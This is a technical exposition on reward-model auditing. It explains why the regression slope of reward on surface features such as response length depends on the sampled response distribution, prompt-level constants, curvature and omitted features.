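# Why linear reliance coefficients depend on the sampling distribution of responses

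## What does the slope of reward on a feature measure?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, meant to represent how good the response is. Developers use these rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for steering a language model towards answers that people prefer. People who audit a reward model want to know how much its scores depend on quality and how much they depend on superficial features, such as the length of the response. They usually measure this with a regression, in which they score a set of responses, fit a straight line to reward against length, and read off the slope. The slope is well defined, but it depends on the set of responses as well as the reward model, so the same model can have many slopes.

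### How comparisons become a score

RLHF usually runs in three stages, which Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, list as supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a general language model to imitate example answers. They then collect comparisons: an annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The reward model learns from these choices through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is then

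P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. This amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes.

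In the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model is called the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Without a constraint, this would push the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines the objective as reward minus λ times this divergence, with λ = 0.04 in its standard runs.

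A surface feature is a measurable property of a response that is not itself quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives counting rules for several: characters for length, line breaks for paragraphs, the share of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in the query, exclamation marks, and the asterisks that produce bold type. Length has been documented the longest. When Singhal and colleagues ran PPO in three settings, mean output length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on general question answering, from 203 to 257 on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 in dialogue.

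Greater length can raise or lower the reward, depending on the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pad correct answers to school mathematics questions from an average of about 171 words to about 477. It then measured how often five reward models ranked each version above a wrong answer. Length had a statistically significant effect in all five. An older model favoured the padded versions, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, penalised them.

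### The slope needs a distribution

Let f be the feature and let P be the response distribution, meaning the probabilities with which prompts and responses enter the measurement. Among all straight lines a + b·f, take the one with the smallest expected squared error, E_P[(r − a − b·f)²]. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = E_P[r] − b·E_P[f], so the line passes through the point of means. Substituting this back and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero leaves

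β(P) = Cov_P(f, r) / Var_P(f).

This is the reliance coefficient, measured in points of reward per unit of the feature. It depends on P as well as on r and f. The statement "the length slope of this reward model is 0.4" is therefore incomplete without P, just as "the average temperature is 15 degrees" is incomplete without a place. A larger sample from P brings the estimate closer to β(P), but it does not bring β(P) closer to the slope under another distribution Q.

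The derivation holds even if reward is not linear in length. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, treat the slope as a statistical functional, a rule that assigns a number to any joint distribution of the variables. Under P, the average reward at each length traces out the conditional mean curve. The line that best fits the individual rewards also best fits this curve, whatever its shape. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, explain that the definition requires only finite second moments and that no regressor be an exact linear combination of the others. With a single feature and an intercept, the second condition only means that the feature must vary. The definition does not require normally distributed errors, constant noise variance or a causal link between feature and reward.

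The weaker assumptions matter for error bars. Textbook standard errors assume that the relation is linear and the noise has constant variance. "Sandwich" standard errors need neither assumption. When Buja and colleagues compared the two in a regression on 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the ratio between them ranged from 0.58 to 1.84, depending on the regressor. An auditor who reports a reliance coefficient should use sandwich standard errors or a bootstrap that resamples whole observations.

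There is another way to write the slope that makes the role of P easier to see. Draw two responses independently from P, with feature values f and f′ and rewards r and r′. Then

β(P) = E[(f − f′)(r − r′)] / E[(f − f′)²].

The slope is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of responses, with each pair weighted by its squared difference in the feature. If the feature is length, a pair that differs by 300 tokens counts nine times as much as a pair that differs by 100. A new sampling scheme changes the pairs and their weights. Whether this changes the slope depends on the shape of mean reward as a function of length and on what else varies with length.

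*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines "linear reliance" for reward models in the same way, as the coefficients of the best linear approximation under an audit distribution, and stresses that it depends on the reward, the features and the distribution together. Its formula uses raw second moments, E[f·r]/E[f²] for a single feature, and so has no intercept, which can mislead a reader who compares coefficients across papers. For example, a reward model that gives every response five points has a covariance slope of zero on length. If lengths have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the formula without an intercept gives 5·2/(2² + 1²) = 2. Adding a constant to the list of features removes the discrepancy.

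### Correlations, standardised coefficients and edits

Papers on length bias often report another number instead of the slope, most commonly the correlation, which equals β(P) multiplied by the standard deviation of the feature and divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Singhal and colleagues, for instance, measured the correlation between length and reward within sets of eight responses to the same prompt, and found means of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 in their three settings. These correlations are high, but converting them to reward per token requires the two standard deviations.

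A correlation also changes with the spread of the feature, even when the slope stays the same. Suppose reward equals 0.5·f plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1, and two auditors draw samples that differ only in how widely f varies.

| | Feature SD 0.5 | Feature SD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (reward per unit of feature) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Standardised coefficient (reward per SD of feature) | 0.25 | 1.00 |

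An auditor who saw only the correlations might conclude that reliance had tripled. In fact nothing about the reward model differs between the columns.

The standardised coefficient in the last row is the slope multiplied by the feature's standard deviation. Some authors also divide by the standard deviation of the reward, which gives the correlation when there is only one feature. Standardising helps with comparisons because reward models score on different scales, and a change of one exclamation mark is hard to compare with a change of a hundred tokens. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports effects as Cohen's d, a difference in means divided by a standard deviation, to compare several reward models. The drawback is that the unit then depends on the spread of the sample.

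For questions about training, the raw scale has something to be said for it. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying the reward by a constant c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient by c. The size of a raw slope can therefore be weighed against the KL penalty. A standardised slope cannot, unless someone restores the standard deviation. (Some PPO implementations rescale rewards by their spread during training, and then that spread matters too.)

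The effect of editing a response is a different kind of quantity altogether. Here one takes a response, changes the feature, leaves everything else alone and scores it again. Reber and colleagues formalise this for an attribute that is either present or absent as the average treatment effect,

E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))],

where y(1) and y(0) are versions of one response with and without the attribute. They contrast it with the naive difference between the average reward of responses that have the attribute and the average reward of those that lack it. For a feature coded 0 or 1, β(P) is exactly this naive difference. Their objections to it therefore apply in full to anyone who reads a slope as the effect of an edit.

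Reber and colleagues show this most clearly with film reviews. They inserted typing errors only into reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the "effect" of an opening vowel on a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. The naive difference in scores grew more negative as they added errors, because it included the penalty for bad spelling, while their estimate from rewritten reviews stayed near zero. On real reward models, naive estimates of the effect of length were also much larger than causal ones. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

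That conclusion is probably too general. It rests on a handful of reward models and assumes that the unwanted side effects of a language model's rewrites cancel out on average. Fein and colleagues also compared versions of the same answer and found length effects in every model they tested, some of them negative. The film reviews do show that a slope and an edit effect can differ widely on the same reward model.

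The slope and the edit effect are different quantities. In a policy's responses, extra length comes with extra detail, more headings or more repetition, and the slope describes how reward varies with all of these together. Lamparth and colleagues therefore call their coefficient associational and make no causal claim for it. Edit effects also depend on the sample. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect among responses that already have the attribute from the effect among those that lack it, and report that the two can differ substantially. Making edits that change only the attribute is a separate technical problem.

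### Comparisons leave a constant free for each prompt

The training data do not fully determine the reward r. Adding any function c(x) of the prompt alone gives a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt, c(x) cancels in the difference, so every Bradley–Terry probability, the training loss, and every ranking within a prompt stay the same. Therefore, no number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can determine c.

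Adding c(x) to the reward also leaves the optimal policy unchanged in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. That policy gives response y a probability proportional to its probability under the SFT model times exp(r(x, y)/λ). Adding c(x) multiplies this weight by the same factor for every response to the prompt, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

The slope over a pooled set of prompts does change, by Cov_P(f, c)/Var_P(f). Suppose two equally common prompts draw responses that average 100 and 300 tokens, each with a standard deviation of 100. Within each prompt, reward rises by 0.5 for every 100 tokens, and the mean reward of both prompts is zero. The pooled slope is then 0.25 per 100 tokens. Adding two points to the reward of every response to the second prompt raises the pooled slope to 0.75, while subtracting two points instead lowers it to −0.25. All three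 reward models make identical predictions about every same-prompt comparison and would train identical policies, but an auditor using a pooled regression would report three different degrees of reliance, one of them with the opposite sign.

The remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean reward and mean feature value before fitting the line. This gives the within-prompt slope,

β_within(P) = E_P[Cov(f, r | x)] / E_P[Var(f | x)],

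which is 0.5 in all three cases. In terms of pairs, it is the same weighted average as before with only one kind of pair admitted, namely two responses to the same prompt. Those are the differences that annotators' choices inform and that the policy can act on. Lamparth and colleagues show that the centred coefficient is unaffected by any shift c(x), and they draw a useful diagnostic from it. Where the pooled coefficient is large and the centred one small, the apparent reliance sits in differences between prompts, which the policy has no means of exploiting.

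In practice, the prompt-level part of the score is large. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six open reward models to score HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses. Between 34 and 64 per cent of the variance in the scores lay between prompts, compared with about zero for the human ratings of the same responses. In a pooled scatter plot of reward against length on such data, much of the vertical spread would come from prompt-level differences that are absent from the human ratings.

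A reward model's average score for a prompt can carry information. On the older HelpSteer set, where the human ratings do differ from prompt to prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the models' average scores for a prompt correlated with the raters' averages at 0.40 to 0.58. When they subtracted an estimated prompt mean before keeping the top 30 per cent of responses from the whole pool, the selected set was worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. An auditor who wants to know how a reward model will filter a dataset across many prompts therefore has good reason to look at the pooled slope. The within-prompt slope is the better default for questions about what reinforcement learning will do.

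The argument for the free constant holds only when annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that nothing in the theory requires comparisons to stay within a prompt. Comparisons across prompts carry information about prompt levels, and so does training on absolute ratings. The within-prompt slope needs several responses to each prompt and cannot be estimated for a feature that never varies within one. It still depends on P, because centring removes the arbitrary constant but does not change which responses the auditor drew.

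### A running example

A small example with round numbers will make the later calculations easier to follow. Let L be the length of a response in hundreds of tokens, and suppose that the average reward at length L is

m(L) = L − 0.1·L².

Responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens then earn 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1 points on average. The curve peaks at 500 tokens with 2.5 points, and by 800 tokens it is back down to 1.6. Lengths of SFT outputs are roughly normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, that is, 200 tokens give or take 100. ("Roughly", because an exact normal distribution would put about 2 per cent of responses below zero length.)

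This is a toy example whose numbers don't come from a real reward model, but its shape is plausible. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict reward from length alone, for reward models built on two open language models. They report that reward rises strongly and linearly with length for short responses, flattens for longer ones and, in some cases, declines slightly for the longest. Because they fit the network by maximising a correlation, their result supports the shape of the curve but not any particular scale. The toy example's mean length of 200 tokens is close to the 203 that Singhal and colleagues measured for SFT outputs on technical questions.

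The toy example also has only one prompt, so the pooled and within-prompt slopes are the same, and its curve m(L) does not depend on which responses the auditor samples. Any difference between two slopes in this example must therefore come from the distribution of lengths. Neither condition holds for real reward models.

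## Why does the slope change when reward is a curve rather than a straight line?

The slope of a straight line fitted to part of a curve depends on how steep the curve is there. In the toy example, the curve rises for responses of around 200 tokens and falls for responses of around 800 tokens.

### The proposition and its proof

Buja and colleagues state that all response distributions with a given conditional mean curve have the same least-squares slope if and only if that curve is a straight line. The point goes back to the econometrician Halbert White's *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980).

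The proof is short. Let F be the feature value of a response drawn from P, and split its reward into m(F) plus a remainder. By the definition of m, the remainder averages zero at every value of F, so its covariance with F is zero. The reliance coefficient then becomes

β(P) = Cov_P(F, m(F)) / Var_P(F).

The slope therefore depends only on the curve and the distribution of the feature, not on how far individual rewards scatter around the curve.

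If m is linear, with m(F) = a + b·F, then Cov_P(F, m(F)) = b·Var_P(F), so the slope is b for every P.

Suppose a distribution puts half its probability on each of two feature values, s and t. The least-squares line passes through the curve m at both values, so its slope is (m(t) − m(s))/(t − s). If this slope were the same number b for every pair, then holding s fixed would give m(t) = m(s) + b·(t − s) for all t, which is a straight line. So if m is curved, at least two pairs give different slopes. Buja and colleagues use the same construction with p + 1 points for p features and an intercept.

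In the toy example, equal numbers of 100-token and 300-token responses give a slope of (2.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.6 points per 100 tokens. Equal numbers of 500-token and 800-token responses give (1.6 − 2.5)/3 = −0.3. Responses clustered narrowly around these lengths, rather than exactly at them, would give nearly the same slopes.

Two different distributions may happen to give the same slope, so the proposition does not imply that every change of sample moves it. The proposition also assumes that the curve stays fixed. In practice, a new sample can change the curve too, if another feature that affects reward varies with length.

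Curvature also adds to the sampling error of the slope. Even if length alone determined reward in the toy example, with no scatter, two random samples would contain different lengths and so give different lines. For 100 responses with normally distributed lengths (mean 200 tokens, standard deviation 100), the large-sample standard error of the slope is about 0.032. The textbook formula, which treats the bend as ordinary noise, gives 0.014. This is one reason to use the sandwich or bootstrap standard errors recommended earlier.

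### How the slope averages the curve

The proposition says that the slope can change without saying by how much. A formula that Shlomo Yitzhaki published in 1996 fills the gap. Let 1[F > t] equal 1 when F exceeds t and 0 otherwise, and let a be the lowest feature value in the sample. The height of the curve at F is its height at a plus everything it gains between a and F:

m(F) = m(a) + ∫ m′(t)·1[F > t] dt,

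where m′(t) is the local slope of the curve at t and the integral runs upwards from a. Taking the covariance of both sides with F and dividing by the variance gives

β(P) = ∫ m′(t)·w(t) dt, with w(t) = Cov(F, 1[F > t]) / Var(F).

The weights are never negative, because responses above t have a higher average F than the whole sample. They also sum to one, because the line m(t) = t has a local slope of 1 everywhere and a least-squares slope of 1. The reliance coefficient is therefore a weighted average of local slopes, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. In the toy example, the local slope at length L is 1 − 0.2·L, with L in hundreds of tokens, so any sample with lengths between 100 and 400 tokens gives a slope between 0.2 and 0.8. If a curve rises over the whole sampled range, no sample from that range can give a negative slope.

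*Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (2025) notes that the weight rises up to the mean of the feature, falls after it, and reaches zero at both ends of the range. This holds for any distribution, even one with few responses near its mean. *Empirical Decomposition of the IV-OLS Gap with Heterogeneous and Nonlinear Effects* (2021) derives the weight at a feature value t from the pairs of responses that straddle t, counting each pair in proportion to the distance between its two responses. The weight is higher in the middle of the distribution because many widely separated pairs straddle points there, while few pairs straddle a point near the edge.

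An individual response of average length has almost no influence on the slope. In Buja and colleagues' formula for single cases, each response contributes the slope of the line from the point of means to itself, weighted in proportion to its squared distance from the mean length. Unusually short and unusually long responses therefore have the most influence, and a few very long ones can change the coefficient a good deal. However, the lines from the point of means to these responses still cross the middle of the curve.

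Suppose response lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 tokens, so that short responses are common and a few are very long. Only 14 per cent of responses exceed 400 tokens, but the part of the curve beyond 400 tokens receives 41 per cent of the weight.

For a normal distribution the weights take their simplest form. The numerator of w(t) works out to the variance multiplied by the density at t, so w(t) is the density itself. It follows that

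β(P) = E_P[m′(F)].

The slope then equals the expected local slope, which is the steepness of the curve at each response's length, averaged over responses. Econometricians call this the average partial effect. For other distributions, the slope and this average usually differ, as in the exponential case. Even when they agree, m′ describes how average reward differs between responses of slightly different lengths. It gives the effect of lengthening a response only if nothing else that affects reward varies with length.

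### The toy example at different mean lengths

For m(L) = L − 0.1·L², let μ be the mean length and D = L − μ the deviation from it. Then L² = μ² + 2μD + D², and its covariance with L is 2μ·Var(L) + E[D³]. Substituting this into the formula for the slope gives

β = 1 − 0.2·μ − 0.1·E[D³]/Var(L).

When lengths are symmetric around their mean, E[D³] is zero and the slope is 1 − 0.2·μ, which does not depend on the spread of lengths. Two symmetric samples with the same mean therefore give the same slope, even if one is much wider than the other.

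When the length distribution is asymmetric, the last term equals 0.1 times the standard deviation times the skewness, where skewness is E[D³] divided by the cube of the standard deviation. *Residualised Treatment Intensity and the Estimation of Average Partial Effects* (2025) generalises this to polynomial curves, where each power of the feature contributes its average local slope multiplied by a ratio of moments.

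| Mean length | Slope, symmetric lengths | Slope, skewness 1 and SD 100 tokens | Share of the curve's variance that the line captures (normal lengths, SD 100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.6 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 400 tokens | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% |
| 800 tokens | −0.6 | −0.7 | 95% |

As the last column shows, a straight line fits the curve very closely both around 200 tokens and around 800 tokens, yet the two lines have slopes of opposite sign. Buja and colleagues point out that approximations generally work better over narrow ranges, so a model is more likely to look correct there. A good straight-line fit on one set of responses is therefore evidence about the curve only within the range of lengths those responses cover.

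Response lengths cannot fall below zero and often have a long upper tail, so positive skewness is more likely in practice. The exponential sample described above has a mean of 200 tokens, a standard deviation of 200 tokens and a skewness of 2, which gives a slope of 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. A symmetric sample with the same mean has a slope of 0.6. An auditor therefore cannot assume that two samples with the same average length have comparable slopes.

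### Are real reward models curved in length?

The most direct evidence comes from a network that Zhao and colleagues fitted to predict their reward models' scores from response length alone. They built the reward models on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B and trained them on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of human judgements on the helpfulness and harmlessness of assistant responses. The fitted curve began to flatten at about 100 tokens.

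Zhao and colleagues' May 2025 preprint used Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted the curve using both the correlation and a squared-error term, which ties the curve to the actual size of the rewards. Reward rose almost linearly with length below 100 tokens, rose more slowly and unsteadily from 100 to 200, and had no relation to length distinguishable from noise above 200. The two versions differ on whether reward still rises between 100 and 200 tokens, but in both it rises far more steeply below 100 than above.

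Suppose, as an idealised version of this shape, that average reward rises by b per token up to 100 tokens and is flat afterwards. By Yitzhaki's formula, the slope is b times the total weight below 100 tokens. If lengths are normally distributed, that weight is the share of responses shorter than 100 tokens. With a mean of 80 tokens and a standard deviation of 30, the slope is about 0.75·b. With a mean of 150 and the same standard deviation, it is about 0.05·b. The reward model is the same in both cases, but an auditor with the second sample might well report that it has no length bias.

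A plateau of this kind pushes the slope towards zero but cannot reverse its sign. The sign reverses only if reward declines at greater lengths, and the declines that Zhao and colleagues found were slight and did not appear in every case. The toy example's change from 0.6 to −0.6 is therefore less well supported than a fall from a large slope to a negligible one. Evidence on long responses is also limited, since the plotted fits extend only to about 300 tokens and many responses are now longer.

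Zhao and colleagues also compared ways of removing the length effect. On about 5,000 held-out comparisons, the original Qwen reward model matched the annotators' choice 80.7 per cent of the time when they had chosen the longer response and 56.9 per cent of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token reduced this gap from 24 points to 21. Retraining the reward model to be uncorrelated with the fitted curve reduced it to 8, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.8 per cent. For the Gemma model, the gap fell from 33 points to 28 with the fixed penalty and to 3 with the curve. The curve-based method did better for both models, but curvature may not be the reason, because the fixed penalty may have been too small and the second method also retrained the model.

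Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, covered many more reward models with a method that needs no retraining. They took the published scores of 33 models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. For each of the 5,970 responses, they fitted a straight line to the rewards of the responses closest to it in length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and used the line to predict the reward at that response's length. They then repeated the fit with less weight on outliers and subtracted the prediction from the original reward. The slope of each local line is a reliance coefficient for a distribution concentrated around one length, so together the lines trace the conditional mean curve.

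The absolute rank correlation between reward and length averaged 0.293 across the 33 models before any correction, 0.209 after a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character, and 0.023 after the local regression. These figures do not prove that the curves bend. Huang and colleagues applied the same penalty to every model, although the models score on different scales and some already preferred shorter responses. Fitting a separate straight line to each model would also have removed the ordinary correlation with length, since least-squares residuals are always uncorrelated with the feature.

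The sensitivity checks suggest, if anything, that curvature is mild on this benchmark. Huang and colleagues varied the share of the data used in each local fit from 10 to 100 per cent. The average gain in benchmark score stayed between 2.68 and 2.96 points, and wide neighbourhoods did slightly better than narrow ones. Narrow neighbourhoods would normally do better if the curves bent strongly, although narrow fits are also noisier with fewer than 6,000 responses.

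Huang and colleagues also found that the fixed penalty that helped on RewardBench was less effective on AlpacaEval, where 184 language models had answered the same 805 instructions. On RewardBench, 60 per cent of pairs differed by fewer than 600 characters, compared with under 40 per cent on AlpacaEval. They conclude that the right penalty depends on the distribution of lengths as well as on the scale of the reward model. This would be expected if the curves flatten, because a penalty per character that suits small differences in length would then be too high for large ones.

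None of this shows whether the curve represents bias. Lamparth and colleagues consider the flattening consistent with longer responses carrying less information per token, and they hold that part of the link between length and reward reflects real informativeness. Huang's method instead assumes that true quality does not vary with length on average. Huang and colleagues report that choosing the shorter response is right 60 per cent of the time on RewardBench, so the assumption fails there. The argument about slopes holds either way because it depends only on the curve's shape.

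### Does the slope of a wrong model mean anything?

If reward is not linear in length, it does not change by the same number of points with each added token. One could argue that a regression slope then estimates something that does not exist. The statistician David Freedman made a well-known objection of this kind. In a passage that Buja and colleagues quote, he sees no clear reason for practitioners to worry about how much an estimate of "the wrong parameter" varies.

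They reply that the parameter is not wrong in itself and only needs a useful interpretation. Whatever the shape of the curve, the slope remains a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of responses. In a companion paper, *Models as Approximations — Part II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) separate defining a quantity from deciding whether it is meaningful for a given population. They call a slope well-specified when it does not depend on the distribution of the feature. By the proposition above, a length slope is well-specified only if average reward is a straight line in length.

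The reply succeeds for claims about one population, such as the definite statement that among this model's outputs, longer responses score higher by 0.6 points per 100 tokens on average. Freedman's objection still applies to the shorter claim that the reward model awards 0.6 points per 100 tokens, because that claim doesn't specify the population. Similarly, a slope of zero doesn't mean that reward is unrelated to length. With lengths distributed symmetrically around 500 tokens, the toy slope is exactly zero, yet average reward is 0.4 points lower at 300 or 700 tokens than at 500.

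Berk and colleagues imagine a study of income and education in which one curve holds for men and women alike, but the two groups have different levels of education. Straight lines fitted separately to each group have different slopes because the groups lie on different parts of the curve, but an analyst may conclude that employers reward education differently by gender. An auditor who compares length slopes for coding prompts and casual conversation could make the same mistake and conclude that the reward model treats length differently in the two domains.

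An auditor could fit a curve instead of a line. Berk and colleagues warn that repeated searches for a better-fitting model can invalidate later inference, and they list practical reasons for keeping a simple line, such as conventional units and ease of interpretation. The problem with repeated searches is milder for reward models than for most social data, because an auditor can usually generate and score fresh responses after choosing the form of the curve. It becomes more serious with many features. A bend in one feature is visible in a scatter plot, but Buja and colleagues warn that the effects of differences between joint distributions of several features can be virtually impossible to diagnose from summaries of each feature alone.

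For a single feature such as length, a simple check for curvature is to split the sample at the median and fit a straight line to each half. If reward is linear in length, the two slopes agree up to sampling error. In the toy example, where lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, the slope is 0.82 in the shorter half and 0.38 in the longer half, even though a single line through the whole sample captures 95 per cent of the curve's variance.

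## Why can the slope change even when reward is linear in every feature?

A reward model scores the whole response, so the average reward at 300 tokens depends on what else 300-token responses contain, which differs between policies. One policy may reach 300 tokens by adding worked examples, another by repeating its opening paragraph. The conditional mean curve then differs between the two sets of responses. The proposition that a straight curve gives the same slope everywhere doesn't apply here, because Buja and colleagues state it only for distributions that share a curve.

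### The omitted-feature formula

Suppose that reward depends on two features through r = a + w_F·F + w_G·G + e, where e is a remainder uncorrelated with F. The weights w_F and w_G belong to the reward model and stay the same for every sample. An auditor measures F but not G. The covariance of F with the reward is

Cov(F, r) = w_F·Var(F) + w_G·Cov(F, G),

and dividing by the variance of F gives

β(P) = w_F + w_G·Cov_P(F, G) / Var_P(F).

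The ratio at the end is the least-squares slope of G on F, or the average rise in G per unit of F among the sampled responses. It therefore depends on the policy that generated those responses and not on the reward model. Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias, although it is a bias only if the auditor wants to estimate w_F.

For example, suppose reward = 0.2·L + 1.0·G, where L is length in hundreds of tokens and G is a score for relevant detail.

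| Detail in longer responses | Change in G per 100 tokens | Slope of reward on length |
|---|---|---|
| More | +0.5 | 0.7 |
| The same | 0 | 0.2 |
| Less | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The same reward model produces all three rows, but an auditor with the first sample would report a strong preference for long responses, and one with the last would report a preference for short ones.

If average detail changes linearly with length in all three samples, average reward does too, so the conditional mean curve is a straight line in each. Splitting the sample at the median length, as suggested earlier, would then find no curvature, even though the slope may not hold for the next policy's responses.

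The formula also gives another explanation for curves that flatten. If detail rises quickly over the first hundred tokens and slowly afterwards, average reward will do the same, even though the reward model is linear in both features. The flattening that Zhao and colleagues found could have this cause, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations from a plot of reward against length.

The second term equals w_G times the correlation between F and G times SD(G)/SD(F). Since a correlation lies between −1 and 1, the slope can differ from w_F by at most |w_G|·SD(G)/SD(F). If length and detail both have a standard deviation of 1 in the example, the slope can be anywhere from −0.8 to 1.2. The slope can also change while the correlation stays the same. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 0.7 to 0.45 if the standard deviation of length doubles.

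Each additional omitted feature adds a term of the same form, and these terms can cancel. Two samples with the same slope may therefore contain very different responses.

Lamparth and colleagues measured one such link between features, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They collected 14,375 open-ended responses from eight language models to posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that a language model judged to endorse the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. If a reward model also favours endorsement, this link lowers its length slope on these responses. But the link depends on how endorsement is measured. When the researchers used binary verdicts elicited separately from the same models, the difference was only 15 characters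 and not reliably different from zero.

### When a feature pays only in some responses

So far each feature has earned the same reward wherever it occurs. Features can also interact, so that one of them pays more, or only pays at all, when another is present. The simplest case adds a product term:

r = a + w_F·F + w_G·G + w_FG·F·G + e.

For any fixed value of G, reward is still a straight line in F, with slope w_F + w_FG·G. If F and G are independent, the reliance coefficient is

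β(P) = w_F + w_FG·E_P[G].

When reward includes the product of F and G, the slope on F depends on the average level of G, even if the two features are independent. Without the product term, a feature independent of F has no effect on the slope. Suppose that reward rises by 0.6 points per 100 tokens in explanations and not at all in small talk, and that both have the same distribution of lengths and the same average reward. The slope is 0.15 points per 100 tokens in a sample with 25 per cent explanations and 0.45 in a sample with 75 per cent.

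*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports how several reward models scored single tokens as answers to questions about the "greatest", "best" and "worst" thing. Tokens with more positive sentiment, according to a standard word list, tended to score higher for "greatest" and "best" and lower for "worst", a pattern largely consistent across models. This is sensible, since a negative word is a better answer to a question about the worst thing. An auditor who regressed reward on sentiment over a mixture of these questions would get a coefficient that depended heavily on the proportion of each question.

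### Pooling responses across prompts

Some prompts attract longer answers than others, and some receive higher average scores. A regression that pools all responses combines these differences between prompts with the differences between answers to the same prompt. By the law of total covariance,

Cov(f, r) = E[Cov(f, r | x)] + Cov(E[f | x], E[r | x]).

Dividing by the variance of f gives

β_pooled = (1 − s)·β_within + s·β_between.

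Here s is the share of the feature's variance that lies between prompts, and β_between is the slope of the line through the prompts' average feature values and average rewards. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the within-prompt and between-prompt slopes, so it differs in sign from the within-prompt slope whenever the weighted between-prompt slope has the opposite sign and is large enough.

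The first section showed that same-prompt comparisons do not determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards, so equivalent reward models can have different pooled slopes. The pooled slope can also change when the reward model stays the same. For example, an easy prompt and a hard prompt might be equally common, with reward = 0.5·L + c(x), where c(x) is three points lower for the hard prompt. Within each prompt, length has a standard deviation of 100 tokens.

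| Mean length, easy prompt | Mean length, hard prompt | Within-prompt slope | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 200 tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 150 tokens | 250 tokens | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The constant c(x) acts as an omitted feature with a weight of 1. It has no effect on the slope when a policy writes equally long answers to both prompts. When a policy writes longer answers to the hard prompt, longer answers tend to come from the lower-scoring prompt, so the pooled slope turns negative even though longer answers still score higher within each prompt.

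This reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) credits the first description to a 1951 paper by Simpson, but notes that Pearson and Yule had mentioned similar effects around 1900.

Lamparth and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they re-tested Huang and colleagues' length correction on five real reward models. On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses were pooled across prompts. Within prompts, the four state-of-the-art models all ended with negative correlations, three of them larger in absolute value than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models ended with positive within-prompt correlations. An auditor who looked only at the pooled AlpacaEval figure would have concluded that the length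 effect was almost gone.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that differences between prompts can dominate a pooled statistic. The study measures agreement between a language model's quality scores and reference labels rather than reliance on a surface feature, but the arithmetic is the same. Over 5,000 prompts with four responses each, the correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 when pooled and 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74 per cent of the variance in the scores and 81 per cent of the variance in the labels. These figures imply that within-prompt agreement contributed only about 0.06 of the pooled 0.47. Choosing the top-scoring response to each prompt achieved 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

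Early work on length bias measured correlations both across prompts and within them. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots reward against length for 4,000 SFT outputs in one figure and reports a strong correlation. Some of that correlation may come from prompts whose answers tend to be both long and high-scoring, and the figure cannot show how much. The within-prompt correlations that Singhal and colleagues reported the same year avoid this problem because they compare answers to the same prompt.

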